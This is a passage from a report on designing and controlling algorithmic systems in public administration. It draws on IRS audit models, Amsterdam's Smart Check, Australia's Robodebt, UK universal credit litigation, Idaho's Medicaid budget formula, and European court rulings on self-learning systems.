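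A much simpler model, similar to the type the IRS has historically used, would have found $6.07 billion. The more advanced model that predicted probabilities would therefore have found less revenue, although it was better at the task its developers had given it. An agency that wanted revenue but compared the two models only by their error rates would have chosen the wrong one.

The result changed again in another simulation, where Black and colleagues gave the IRS a fixed budget of $125 million and ranked people by return per dollar spent. The simulated audits then fell almost entirely on people with low incomes, whichever model they used, because an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Part of that difference arises because the IRS audits many poorer taxpayers by letter and treats silence as an admission. Black and colleagues cite research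 on letter audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. In up to 75% of those audits, the IRS found against the taxpayer because of a missing or insufficient answer or undeliverable mail. A target variable taken from such files would partly measure who opens and answers official letters.

The money that an audit finds also leaves out the audit's effect on later tax returns. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that face-to-face audits generally make people's later returns more accurate, while audits by mail sometimes make them less so. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people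 in the bottom half. In the fixed-budget simulation, by contrast, cheap audits of poorer people looked like the best investment. An agency that optimises "return on investment" still has to decide which gains to count, including any change in later compliance.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it, and checked the method against North Carolina voter records in which people had stated their race. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

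Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the EITC. A higher rate of EITC claims among Black taxpayers explains only part of it, because Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants. Software makes most of these selections and does not use race as an input. Elzayn and colleagues therefore looked at what it was trying to find. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claims looks for overclaimed credits, meaning payments from the government to which the taxpayer was not entitled. It could instead look for all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income. They simulated both objectives on the random audits, each time auditing 1.45% of EITC claimants, as the IRS did:

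| How the returns were chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| By the IRS in practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows with "actual" amounts assume the IRS knew those amounts in advance, so they separate the effect of the objective from the effect of bad predictions. Changing the objective reversed the gap. The largest sums of unpaid tax came mostly from people with business income who hid so much of it that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits came mostly from mistakes about which children a taxpayer could claim, and those mistakes were more common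 among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suspect one reason is a rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

Looking for all underreported tax would also be more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, against $23 for other EITC returns, and the returns with substantial business income would go from 3% to 93% of the audits. The additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, but with its present staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants. One argument for the present focus is that many EITC payments are improper. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the share at 32% in 2022, up from 24% in 2020, although many of these payments result from honest mistakes.

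The IRS keeps its real selection model confidential, so these simulations can only approximate it. They are still good evidence that the objective matters, because a simulated search for overclaimed credits produced audit rates close to the real ones and a search for all underreported tax did not. They also suggest that the objective doesn't explain the whole gap in audit rates. The real gap was nearly two percentage points, but it would have been about one if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed. Elzayn and colleagues find signs that prediction errors account for some of the difference. Congress had not required the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting, so the agency is responsible for that choice.

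### Amsterdam's fairness constraint

An agency can also add a constraint, a condition the system must meet while it pursues its objective. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a machine-learning system it began designing in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project in detail. Caseworkers had been choosing the applications, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher proportion that found errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

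The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained it on the results of 3,400 past investigations. People described its target in different ways. City documents referred to incorrect applications, while the Dutch government's algorithm register referred to applications that "required further investigation". The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, called the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and asked the city to stop. Errors on a form, caseworkers' suspicions and fraud are three different target variables, and the project looks far more reasonable if the target is errors than if it is fraud.

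Amsterdam chose the constraint that applicants who had done nothing wrong should be equally likely to be investigated, whichever group they belonged to. In the benefits agency, 96,000 people have not been overpaid. A system that aims to find as many overpaid claims as possible would needlessly review 3.1% of these people, and one that aims to find as much overpaid money as possible, 4.4%. Amsterdam's constraint would require this percentage to be about the same for, say, citizens and foreign nationals, but would not limit how high it could be.

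In May 2022 the first version failed this test. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city had also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made significant errors and more weight to Western applicants who had made such errors. After that, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate, and the city tried it on real applications.

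The pilot failed. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. Reweighting had balanced the model by nationality on old cases, which did not guarantee balance for other groups or among new applicants. Black and colleagues found a similar problem in their tax simulations. They trained a model to audit every income group at the same rate, but the rates came out unequal once the simulated IRS could audit only the top 0.644%. Two other fairness constraints reduced their probability model's revenue from $3.05 billion, one to $0.69 billion and the other to $0.53 billion. Predicting amounts instead of probabilities, without any fairness constraint, had moved audits towards richer taxpayers and more than tripled the revenue. An agency that dislikes who its system selects should therefore reconsider what the system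 predicts before adding a correction.

Amsterdam also had to choose among definitions of fairness that can conflict. Wang and colleagues point to a mathematical result about calibrated scores, where a score of 30% means a 30% chance in every group. If two groups have different rates of error in their applications, a calibrated score cannot also produce the same rate of wrongful flags among their innocent members, except in unrealistic cases such as perfect prediction. So officials have to decide which kind of equality matters more for the power they are using.

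### Relevant factors and proper purposes

Courts have tests for choices of this kind, although they developed them for human decisions. One is the rule against using a power for the wrong purpose, which the mayor with the competing bar broke. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), milk producers asked a British minister to send their complaint about prices to an investigating committee. He refused, partly because people would have expected him to act if the committee upheld the complaint. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that he had to use his discretion to promote the statute's policy and objects, which did not include avoiding embarrassment.

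Another test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court said that an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem.

If an agency's statute lets it reclaim overpayments, it should not fail the purpose test merely because it aims to recover money. The problem arises when its objective rewards something else. Suppose the benefits agency copied the IRS's practice of treating silence as an admission and ranked claims by money recovered per hour of work. The software would learn to select people who don't answer letters, perhaps because they are ill or can't read them. No legislature grants a power to review claims so that an agency can collect from people who fail to defend themselves. A finance ministry's savings target raises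 a similar difficulty. It may be a good reason to pay for more reviews, but it is no reason to doubt a particular claim.

The relevant-factors test is harder for an optimising system to meet, because factors outside its objective and constraints do not affect the ranking. If the statute tells the agency to consider hardship before it demands repayment, a system that only chooses files for review can leave hardship to the official who opens the file, but a system that also sends the demands cannot. An input can also fail the test even if it improves the predictions. In Bell's example of truck licences that depend on credit scores, a statistical link does not make a factor legally relevant.

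In the United States, it may be hard to get a court to apply these tests to the selection of cases. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, find it unclear whether courts can review enforcement algorithms under the Administrative Procedure Act. They add that being singled out and having to defend oneself is a burden even for someone who wins. The agency's own lawyers may therefore be the only people who compare the objective with the statute, unless the agency invites public comment on the objective.

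They need something in writing to compare. Engstrom and Ho recall Sunnyvale, a Californian city that the Clinton administration praised in the 1990s for measuring everything its departments did. When its overall performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it dropped the index. To prevent this, managers should write down the objective before they see any results, together with what each step from the statute leaves out. The benefits agency could write:

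"The Act requires us to pay the right amount. We will rank claims by the expected size of the error, whether we paid too much or too little. We measure errors by what reviewers found in past files, so we have no measure of errors in claims that nobody reviewed. The ranking does not account for hardship, which an official will consider before any demand for repayment. We accept up to 4,000 reviews a year that find no error."

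A lawyer, an auditor or a claimants' group could argue with every sentence of that.

### The case against predicting at all

Wang and colleagues think that better objectives will not fix many of these systems. They criticise "predictive optimization", in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. In each of the eight, they found full or partial evidence of all seven flaws they had identified, including the mismatch between construct and target variable. They argue that such systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise, and that technical fixes cannot remove the flaws. They conclude that people should presume these systems illegitimate until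 the developers and the agencies that deploy them show otherwise.

Wang and colleagues say they have found no real problem in which an official needs only a prediction to decide what to do. Supporters of predictive systems have compared them to a weather forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. But a student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't keep her. A high bail amount, set because a court expects a defendant to reoffend, can make reoffending more likely.

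Choosing claims for review is closer to the umbrella than most of their examples are, because a review can't change whether the agency has already overpaid a claim. Such a system also falls outside a strict reading of their definition, because it predicts what reviewers will find, not what the claimant will do. But the research on audits by mail indicates that reviews affect later behaviour, and the mismatch between construct and target variable is just as serious for a past event as for a future one. The objection is therefore weaker here but still applies.

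Defenders of automation reply that officials also follow objectives, which nobody has written down. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, list well-documented weaknesses of human judgement, such as fatigue and a tendency to favour evidence that confirms existing beliefs. They note that US disability decisions differ markedly from one official to another. They repeat Coglianese's point that an algorithm can't run without a precisely stated goal, and add that an agency can correct one shared algorithm more easily than it can retrain thousands of staff.

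Wang and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that human judgement is noisy and biased, that it doesn't require anyone to state goals, and that the makers of bureaucratic rules seldom test whether the rules work. Smart Check also supports the reply, since the city learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a replacement for them. But a precise goal can still be wrong. The IRS's goal of finding overclaimed credits was explicit, yet it took outside researchers with rare access to show how pursuing it affected Black claimants. Human officials also disagree, and Wang and colleagues see some value in this because it keeps a debate about fairness going, whereas a single model applies one answer to everybody.

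The demand that agencies justify these systems first is reasonable where the state imposes a burden and the person can't go elsewhere, circumstances that Wang and colleagues say call for more justification. Their stronger claim, that redesign can't remove the flaws, fits the tax evidence less well. Changing the predicted quantity left the IRS simulations imperfect but greatly reduced the mismatch between the model's target and what the tax system is supposed to collect. The tax researchers could show this only because the IRS audits some returns at random.

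Most agencies have no such sample and would have to pay for one. If the benefits agency set aside 500 of its 5,000 reviews for randomly chosen claims, it could expect to find about 20 overpaid claims a year, five of them large. That is too few to train a model, but after several years the sample would give the agency a rough idea of how many errors its chosen objective was missing, including the underpayments nobody had been looking for. Wang and colleagues suggest published categories or partial lotteries as alternatives to prediction, and an agency that lacks the resources to check its target variable in this way has good reason to consider them.

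## Writing the rules, weights and thresholds

Even a well-chosen objective has no effect until someone turns it into rules, weights and thresholds that a computer can follow. A mistake at this stage can go unnoticed for years because the software repeats it consistently.

### Rules that depart from the law

Some wrong rules are errors of translation. Calo and Citron report that programmers put erroneous rules into public benefits systems, mostly by mistake or through inattention. Colorado had such trouble for many years. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), an anti-poverty group, wrote that the state's benefits software was out of date when it was bought in 2004. The software's errors in 2020 included filling in old financial information and giving the wrong due date for a response.

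If the law gives a claimant 30 days to answer and the software allows only 20, she can lose her benefit for missing a deadline that no legislature set. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly ordered the state's departments to redesign the delivery of benefits and replace the existing technology.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the faulty rule was the core of the design. The Department of Human Services paid income support to people who had to report their earnings each fortnight, and it suspected that many were under-reporting their wages. It could check their reports against tax records, but it used those records only as annual totals. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on its investigation into six people connected with the scheme, software divided a person's annual earnings by the 26 fortnights in a year. If the result was higher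 than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department inferred that they had hidden the difference and invited them to prove otherwise. If they didn't, it demanded that they repay the benefits it believed they had been overpaid.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The department divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits. It then bills her for the benefits that someone with that income would not have received, although she owes nothing.

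The annual total and the division in this example are correct. The mistake is to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly earnings. The method also counted errors in only one direction. If a casual worker earned A$600 and nothing in alternate fortnights, her average would be A$300, which is too low for half of the fortnights and too high for the rest. The method looked for fortnights in which the average exceeded the reported income, so only those without earnings would produce a debt. Because the scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 tax year, disproving a debt might require payslips that were five years old.

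From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* describes a later settlement of A$475 million, which still needed court approval. The settlement would bring the government's repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. The article also reports that the official inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

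That inquiry, a Royal Commission, found that averaging did not follow the method the Social Security Act required officials to use to calculate income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Royal Commission found that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging was an unlawful way to determine entitlement before a proposal for the scheme went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015. The proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the proposal. It also concluded that Serena Wilson had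 intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after the Solicitor-General advised against it in September 2019.

Robodebt therefore shows that checking whether a rule is legal achieves little if the people who know the answer can leave it out of the document others use to decide. It is poor evidence that programmers misread statutes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that the two departments document the basis for the assumptions and inputs behind any compliance measure they propose. For Robodebt, this would have meant recording the assumption that each person earned the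 same amount in every fortnight of the year, which few officials would have wanted to sign.

### A faithful rule with a missing exception

Software can also follow a regulation exactly and still produce an unlawful result. *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), an English Court of Appeal judgment, concerned universal credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. A computer calculates the award from the wages a claimant received in each monthly assessment period. The period starts on the day of the month when she first claimed. Parents and some others can earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before the government deducts anything. At the time of the case, the award fell by 63p for each pound earned above that amount.

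Danielle Johnson worked in a school canteen and earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month, which was early if the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. In 2018 her February wages arrived on 28 February and her March wages on 29 March, so both fell in the same period and the next period had no wages.

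She could use only one work allowance, then £192, in a period with two wages, and had no wages to set it against in a period with none. In two ordinary months, the deduction would be 63% of £280 each time, or about £353 in total. When both wages fell in one period, it was 63% of £752, or about £474. Each time this happened, she lost about £121. A claimant with her dates had four periods without wages in 2018, which fits her own estimate that she was losing about £500 a year. Her monthly award also swung between about £480 and more than £900, although her job and pay had not changed. Claire Woods, who brought a similar case, turned down a promotion because two of the higher salaries in one period would have left her with no award.

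The regulation required the calculation to be "based on" the amounts received. A lower court had tried to solve the problem by reading this phrase as allowing a payment to be moved into the month to which it belonged, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation, without an official judging which month each payment related to, and that the regulation had to work for commission, lump sums and casual earnings as well as salaries. The programmers had therefore coded the rule correctly.

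The three judges nevertheless ruled against the government, because the minister's refusal to write an exception was irrational. Irrationality is a demanding test in English law, which a claimant meets only if no reasonable minister could have made the choice. The government's lawyer accepted that the effect on these women was arbitrary and that no policy justified it. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants, and its timing was predictable from a calendar. Much of it would have been prevented if employers had followed the tax authority's existing instruction to report the contractual pay date when they paid early.

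The department's main defence was that its computer system would be difficult to change. Its witnesses said that the calculator would need rebuilding, at a cost of at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take an official an hour and a half. Rose did not accept that programmers could not make the system recognise two roughly equal payments around a known pay date. She noted that the government had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". She also found no evidence that officials had put this problem to a minister when they designed the benefit.

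The judges did not require an exception for every hard case. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that a system for millions of people needs clear rules, which will fit some of them badly. The ruling did not help people with truly irregular earnings. The judges considered it important that the effect in this case was common, predictable and harmful, that claimants could not avoid it, and that a narrow exception would leave the rest of the scheme alone. Four months later, on 20 October 2020, the government laid new regulations that would let the department move a reported payment to a different assessment period, according to a minister's statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

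An agency can look for both kinds of failure before launch by asking experienced staff to work out awkward cases by hand. The hypothetical benefits agency might choose someone who worked half the year, someone whose employer pays early at Easter, someone with two jobs and someone who moved house mid-month. The staff should start from the statute, because if they use the programmers' specification they will repeat its mistakes. A half-year worker's case would have exposed Robodebt's averaging at once. Ms Johnson's case would have passed this check, because an official applying the regulation by hand would have got the same answer as the computer. So the staff should also mark any result they could not defend to the claimant and send it to whoever has the power to change the rule.

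### Weights built on bad records

Nobody can compare weights derived from data with a statute line by line. The US District Court for the District of Idaho considered a formula with such weights in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who were entitled to institutional care but lived at home or in the community with support from Medicaid, the US public health programme for people with low incomes. Each year the state set a budget that capped the cost of each person's services.

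An assessor visited the person and recorded her needs on a form. For using the toilet, for example, the options were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Software, rather than the assessor, then converted the answers into dollars. For everyone, it started from a figure the state called the constant and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

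In July 2011 Idaho changed the variables, weights and constant in its formula, and many people's budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the reduction, according to Midpage, a legal research site, in its summary of an earlier appeal in the case. The lawsuit forced the state to disclose how it had built the formula.

The state's analysts had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. They threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a person a budget of $24 million. The analysts loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody found out at the time why it had rejected the rest, but a later analysis showed that assessment data were missing. Judge Winmill put the unused share of the sample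 at 66%, but by his own figures it was 79%.

The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. That might be true of a random sample, but these were the records that had survived, and whether a record survived depended partly on who had kept it. The state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented because it had changed its database. The judge added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

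The state also argued that the average participant spent less than her budget allowed. Winmill answered that an average can look adequate while hundreds of people lack the care they need. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of the programme's roughly 3,600 participants. Until the state abolished the practice, a person could reconsider a budget, and this had led to an increase in 62% of cases. That figure probably overstates how often the formula was wrong, because people with bad budgets had more reason to ask. But the state had no better figure, since it had never checked how many people received too little. It knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the state to stop testing and improving the formula during the case.

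Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits in which they had a property right, and therefore violated due process. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly, but he did not demand perfection or name an acceptable error rate.

The parties settled and hoped to have a replacement within two years. A court deadline of June 2022 passed without one, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025) Judge Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for failing to take every reasonable step to comply. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a January briefing on payments to care providers, says that the state has had to go "back to square one". By then, more than 14 years had passed since the state changed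 the weights.

A two-page record of the data would have revealed much of what went wrong in Idaho. An agency can list how many files it discarded at each step and why, and compare the people it dropped with the people it kept, by region, age and type of need. It can test the finished formula on files not used to build it, and examine the people with the largest errors as well as the average error. It should also name the person who must repeat the test and specify the date.

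### Where to set the threshold

The benefits agency's software might estimate the probability that each claim is overpaid. The agency must decide how high that probability has to be before it acts. We can call the harm from wrongly acting on a correct claim *W* and the harm from missing an overpaid claim *M*.

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is overpaid. If the agency acts, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it is wrong, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Acting does less harm when

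*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If wrongly acting is four times as bad as missing a case, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if wrongly acting is only a quarter as bad, it is 0.2.

Legal systems already adjust their standards of proof in this way. The balance of probabilities, meaning "more likely than not", fits cases in which the two mistakes are about equally serious. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is used where convicting an innocent person is considered far worse than acquitting a guilty one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made findings against the two Robodebt officials on the balance of probabilities, but did not refer them to prosecutors because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

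One score may therefore need several thresholds. Opening a file takes some of a claimant's time and causes her some worry, so *W* is small. Stopping her rent money or sending a demand for $3,000 does much more damage if the claim was correct. If an agency set its threshold for file reviews and later used the same scores and threshold to send automatic demands, nobody would have chosen that threshold for demands.

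The difference is larger than most people expect. Suppose the agency buys a more accurate system than those compared in the previous section. With a low threshold, it catches 80% of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. Only 4,000 of the 100,000 claims are overpaid, so the system flags 3,200 of those and 4,800 of the 96,000 correct ones, and 60% of its 8,000 flags are wrong. With a higher threshold, it catches 50% of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. It then flags 2,000 overpaid claims and 960 correct ones, and 32% of its 2,960 flags are wrong.

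The table compares these settings with doing nothing. The last two rows add up the harm, counting each missed overpayment as 1.

| | No flags | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims flagged | 0 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 0 | 960 | 4,800 |
| Overpaid claims missed | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Total harm if a wrong flag counts as ¼ | 4,000 | 2,240 | 2,000 |
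| Total harm if a wrong flag counts as 4 | 4,000 | 5,840 | 20,000 |

If a flag leads only to a review, and a needless review is a quarter as bad as a missed overpayment, the low threshold does the least harm. If a flag means an automatic demand, and a wrong demand is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, both settings are worse than having no system. The software is equally accurate in both rows. A third setting that flags only claims with a probability of overpayment above 0.8 might still justify automatic demands, but it would catch far fewer cases.

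The trade-off can also be calculated from the choice of threshold. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 5,040 flags, 1,200 on overpaid claims and 3,840 on correct ones. Anyone who prefers the low threshold therefore accepts 3.2 more wrong flags for each additional overpayment found. As with the choice of objective, choosing a threshold makes a trade-off even if nobody states it.

The formula needs true probabilities, but many systems produce only a score that ranks cases, such as Allegheny County's scale from 1 to 20. If claims that the software rates at 0.8 turn out to be overpaid only 60% of the time, the benefits agency will act too often. The agency can check the ratings against actual overpayment rates only through random reviews. The harm of an error also varies from case to case. If managers count the harm of a needless review as $967, the break-even value from the earlier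 comparison of objectives, and the harm of a missed overpayment as the money lost, the threshold is about 83% for a $200 overpayment and 24% for a $3,000 one, so no single threshold is right for both.

### Who sets the threshold

A data analyst can fill in the first three rows of the table but has no special knowledge about the last two. Those depend on how much harm to innocent people the state should accept to recover public money, which is a judgement about the purpose of the statute. That judgement belongs to an official who holds power under the statute and must answer to ministers, legislators and courts for the result.

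In practice, someone else can easily end up choosing the threshold. Classification software commonly defaults to a cut-off of 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A contractor may deliver the system with a threshold that suited a previous customer, or managers may set it by the size of the workforce. With capacity for 5,000 reviews a year, the benefits agency could not handle the 8,000 flags that the low threshold produces, so it would raise the threshold until the numbers matched. Capacity is a legitimate limit on how many files staff open, but it has no bearing on whether a claim deserves suspicion. If the agency hired more reviewers next year, the threshold would fall without anyone having decided that more innocent people should go through a review.

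The accountable official should receive the error counts for several thresholds, choose one threshold for each action, and write down the ratio of harms that the choice implies. If the statute sets a standard of proof, she cannot set a threshold below it. A court or a claimants' group can dispute a statement such as "one wrong demand is as bad as four missed overpayments" more easily than "0.8" in a configuration file.

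### What individual officers may decide

The staff who run a system from day to day still make some choices, and the law limits how many can be left to them. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition, in which police cameras scanned the faces of people in public places and compared them with a watchlist. The court found the use of the system unlawful, partly because the rules left too much to individual officers. The rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist, and one category covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence. They also set no criteria for where officers could use the cameras.

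The court was concerned that no published criteria guided individual officers' choices in using a general power. The force could meet this objection by adopting clearer policies of its own. The ruling did not ban the technology or require Parliament to settle every detail. The judges also faulted the force for not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, so officers could not assume that a purchased threshold treated everyone alike.

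*Bridges* concerned the right to private life, so it doesn't automatically govern a benefits office. But Judge Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho reached a similar conclusion on due process grounds. Participants could ask a manager to raise a budget that the formula had set too low, and the manager could agree only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so the criteria that one manager described in her testimony rested on her own judgement. Judge Winmill held that due process required written standards, including a description of the evidence that a participant would need.

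This suggests that managers at the benefits agency should fix in writing the threshold, the kinds of claim the system must leave out and the grounds for overriding a flag. A reviewer can then close a flagged file because the claimant has explained the discrepancy, but cannot lower the threshold for a neighbourhood whose residents she distrusts. If managers exclude a group, such as people in hospital, the exclusion has to be in the software as well as the manual. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that, for compliance programmes, exemptions be clearly documented and the mechanism for applying them be written into the technical specification, unless there is a technical reason why it can't be.

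## Controlling systems that learn and language models

Officials can put a system's objective, threshold and action in writing and still not know what counts against a claimant. This is because a learned system gets its weights from past case files, and a language model's training affects how it applies its instructions. What counts against a claimant can also change after officials have approved the system.

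### How criteria change without a decision

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency's threshold for a review is 15 points. A payroll mismatch adds ten points to a claim's score and a recent change of address adds two, so a woman with both scores 12 and is not reviewed. The agency then stops phoning people who have moved to check their details, so their claims contain more errors. When developers retrain the model on the latest reviews, it gives a change of address seven points. The woman now has 17 points, and the agency reviews her claim. The objective, the threshold and the list of inputs are the same as before, and no official has decided to treat moving house as more suspicious.

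The new weight may well be accurate. A model that nobody retrains goes out of date as jobs, rules and habits change. But a manager who saw the new weight might have preferred to start phoning people again, and automatic retraining never prompts her to consider it.

People use the term "self-learning" for different arrangements. Developers may train a model once and fix its weights before anyone uses it, retrain it every few months and replace the old version, or let it adjust its weights continuously as results come in, with nobody reviewing the changes.

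A language model's behaviour can change too. The provider may replace the model without changing the product's name, and changing one word in the prompt can alter the results for every case. These models also usually choose their words partly at random, so an official who asks the same question about the same claimant twice may get two different answers.

### What courts have required

France's Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which decides whether statutes comply with the constitution, addressed this problem in decision 2018-765 DC, which reviewed a new data-protection law that let agencies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The law's opponents argued that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the agency would not know which rules it had applied and nobody could publish them in advance.

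The Conseil upheld the law but read it narrowly. In its view, the law only let an agency apply rules and criteria it had defined beforehand. The agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it handled her case. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

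Other conditions limit decisions by algorithm alone. The agency must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe its main features. If a protected secret prevents the agency from disclosing how the algorithm works, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. An official considering an internal appeal can't rely on an algorithm alone either. An agency also can't rely solely on an algorithm that processes health data, so a fully automated decision on a disability claim would be hard to defend.

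The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a unit in each country. The unit compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

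It added that AI is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked out a passenger. Officials could then not properly check each match, as they are required to, and the passenger might have no effective way to challenge the match in court.

The rule on changing criteria would allow a model that developers had trained once and then fixed. The concern about opacity still applies to that model, since fixing the weights of thousands of decision trees doesn't make them easier to read. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, found the passage ambiguous and concluded that agencies could probably use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions.

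The Court would have had little reason to mention human intervention or review if it had meant to exclude all learning. The better reading is that an agency may use a learned model if people have reviewed its weights and can explain its results. A regression formula like Allegheny County's could meet that test, but it would be much harder for a random forest to do so.

The Court also required the units to review the criteria regularly, update them as circumstances change and use their experience to reduce the number of innocent people the system flags. The criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against her. Each unit must document its processing, and judges who hear a challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them.

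The German Federal Constitutional Court's ruling *Automated data analysis* (2023) comes closest to a ban on learning by automated systems. It concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their databases and search them for connections between people. Police in Hesse did this with software from the US company Palantir in about 14,000 cases a year, while Hamburg's police had never used their power. According to *Artificial intelligence in court*, a commentary from the German research institute bidt, Hesse did not use AI, but the wording of its law would have allowed it.

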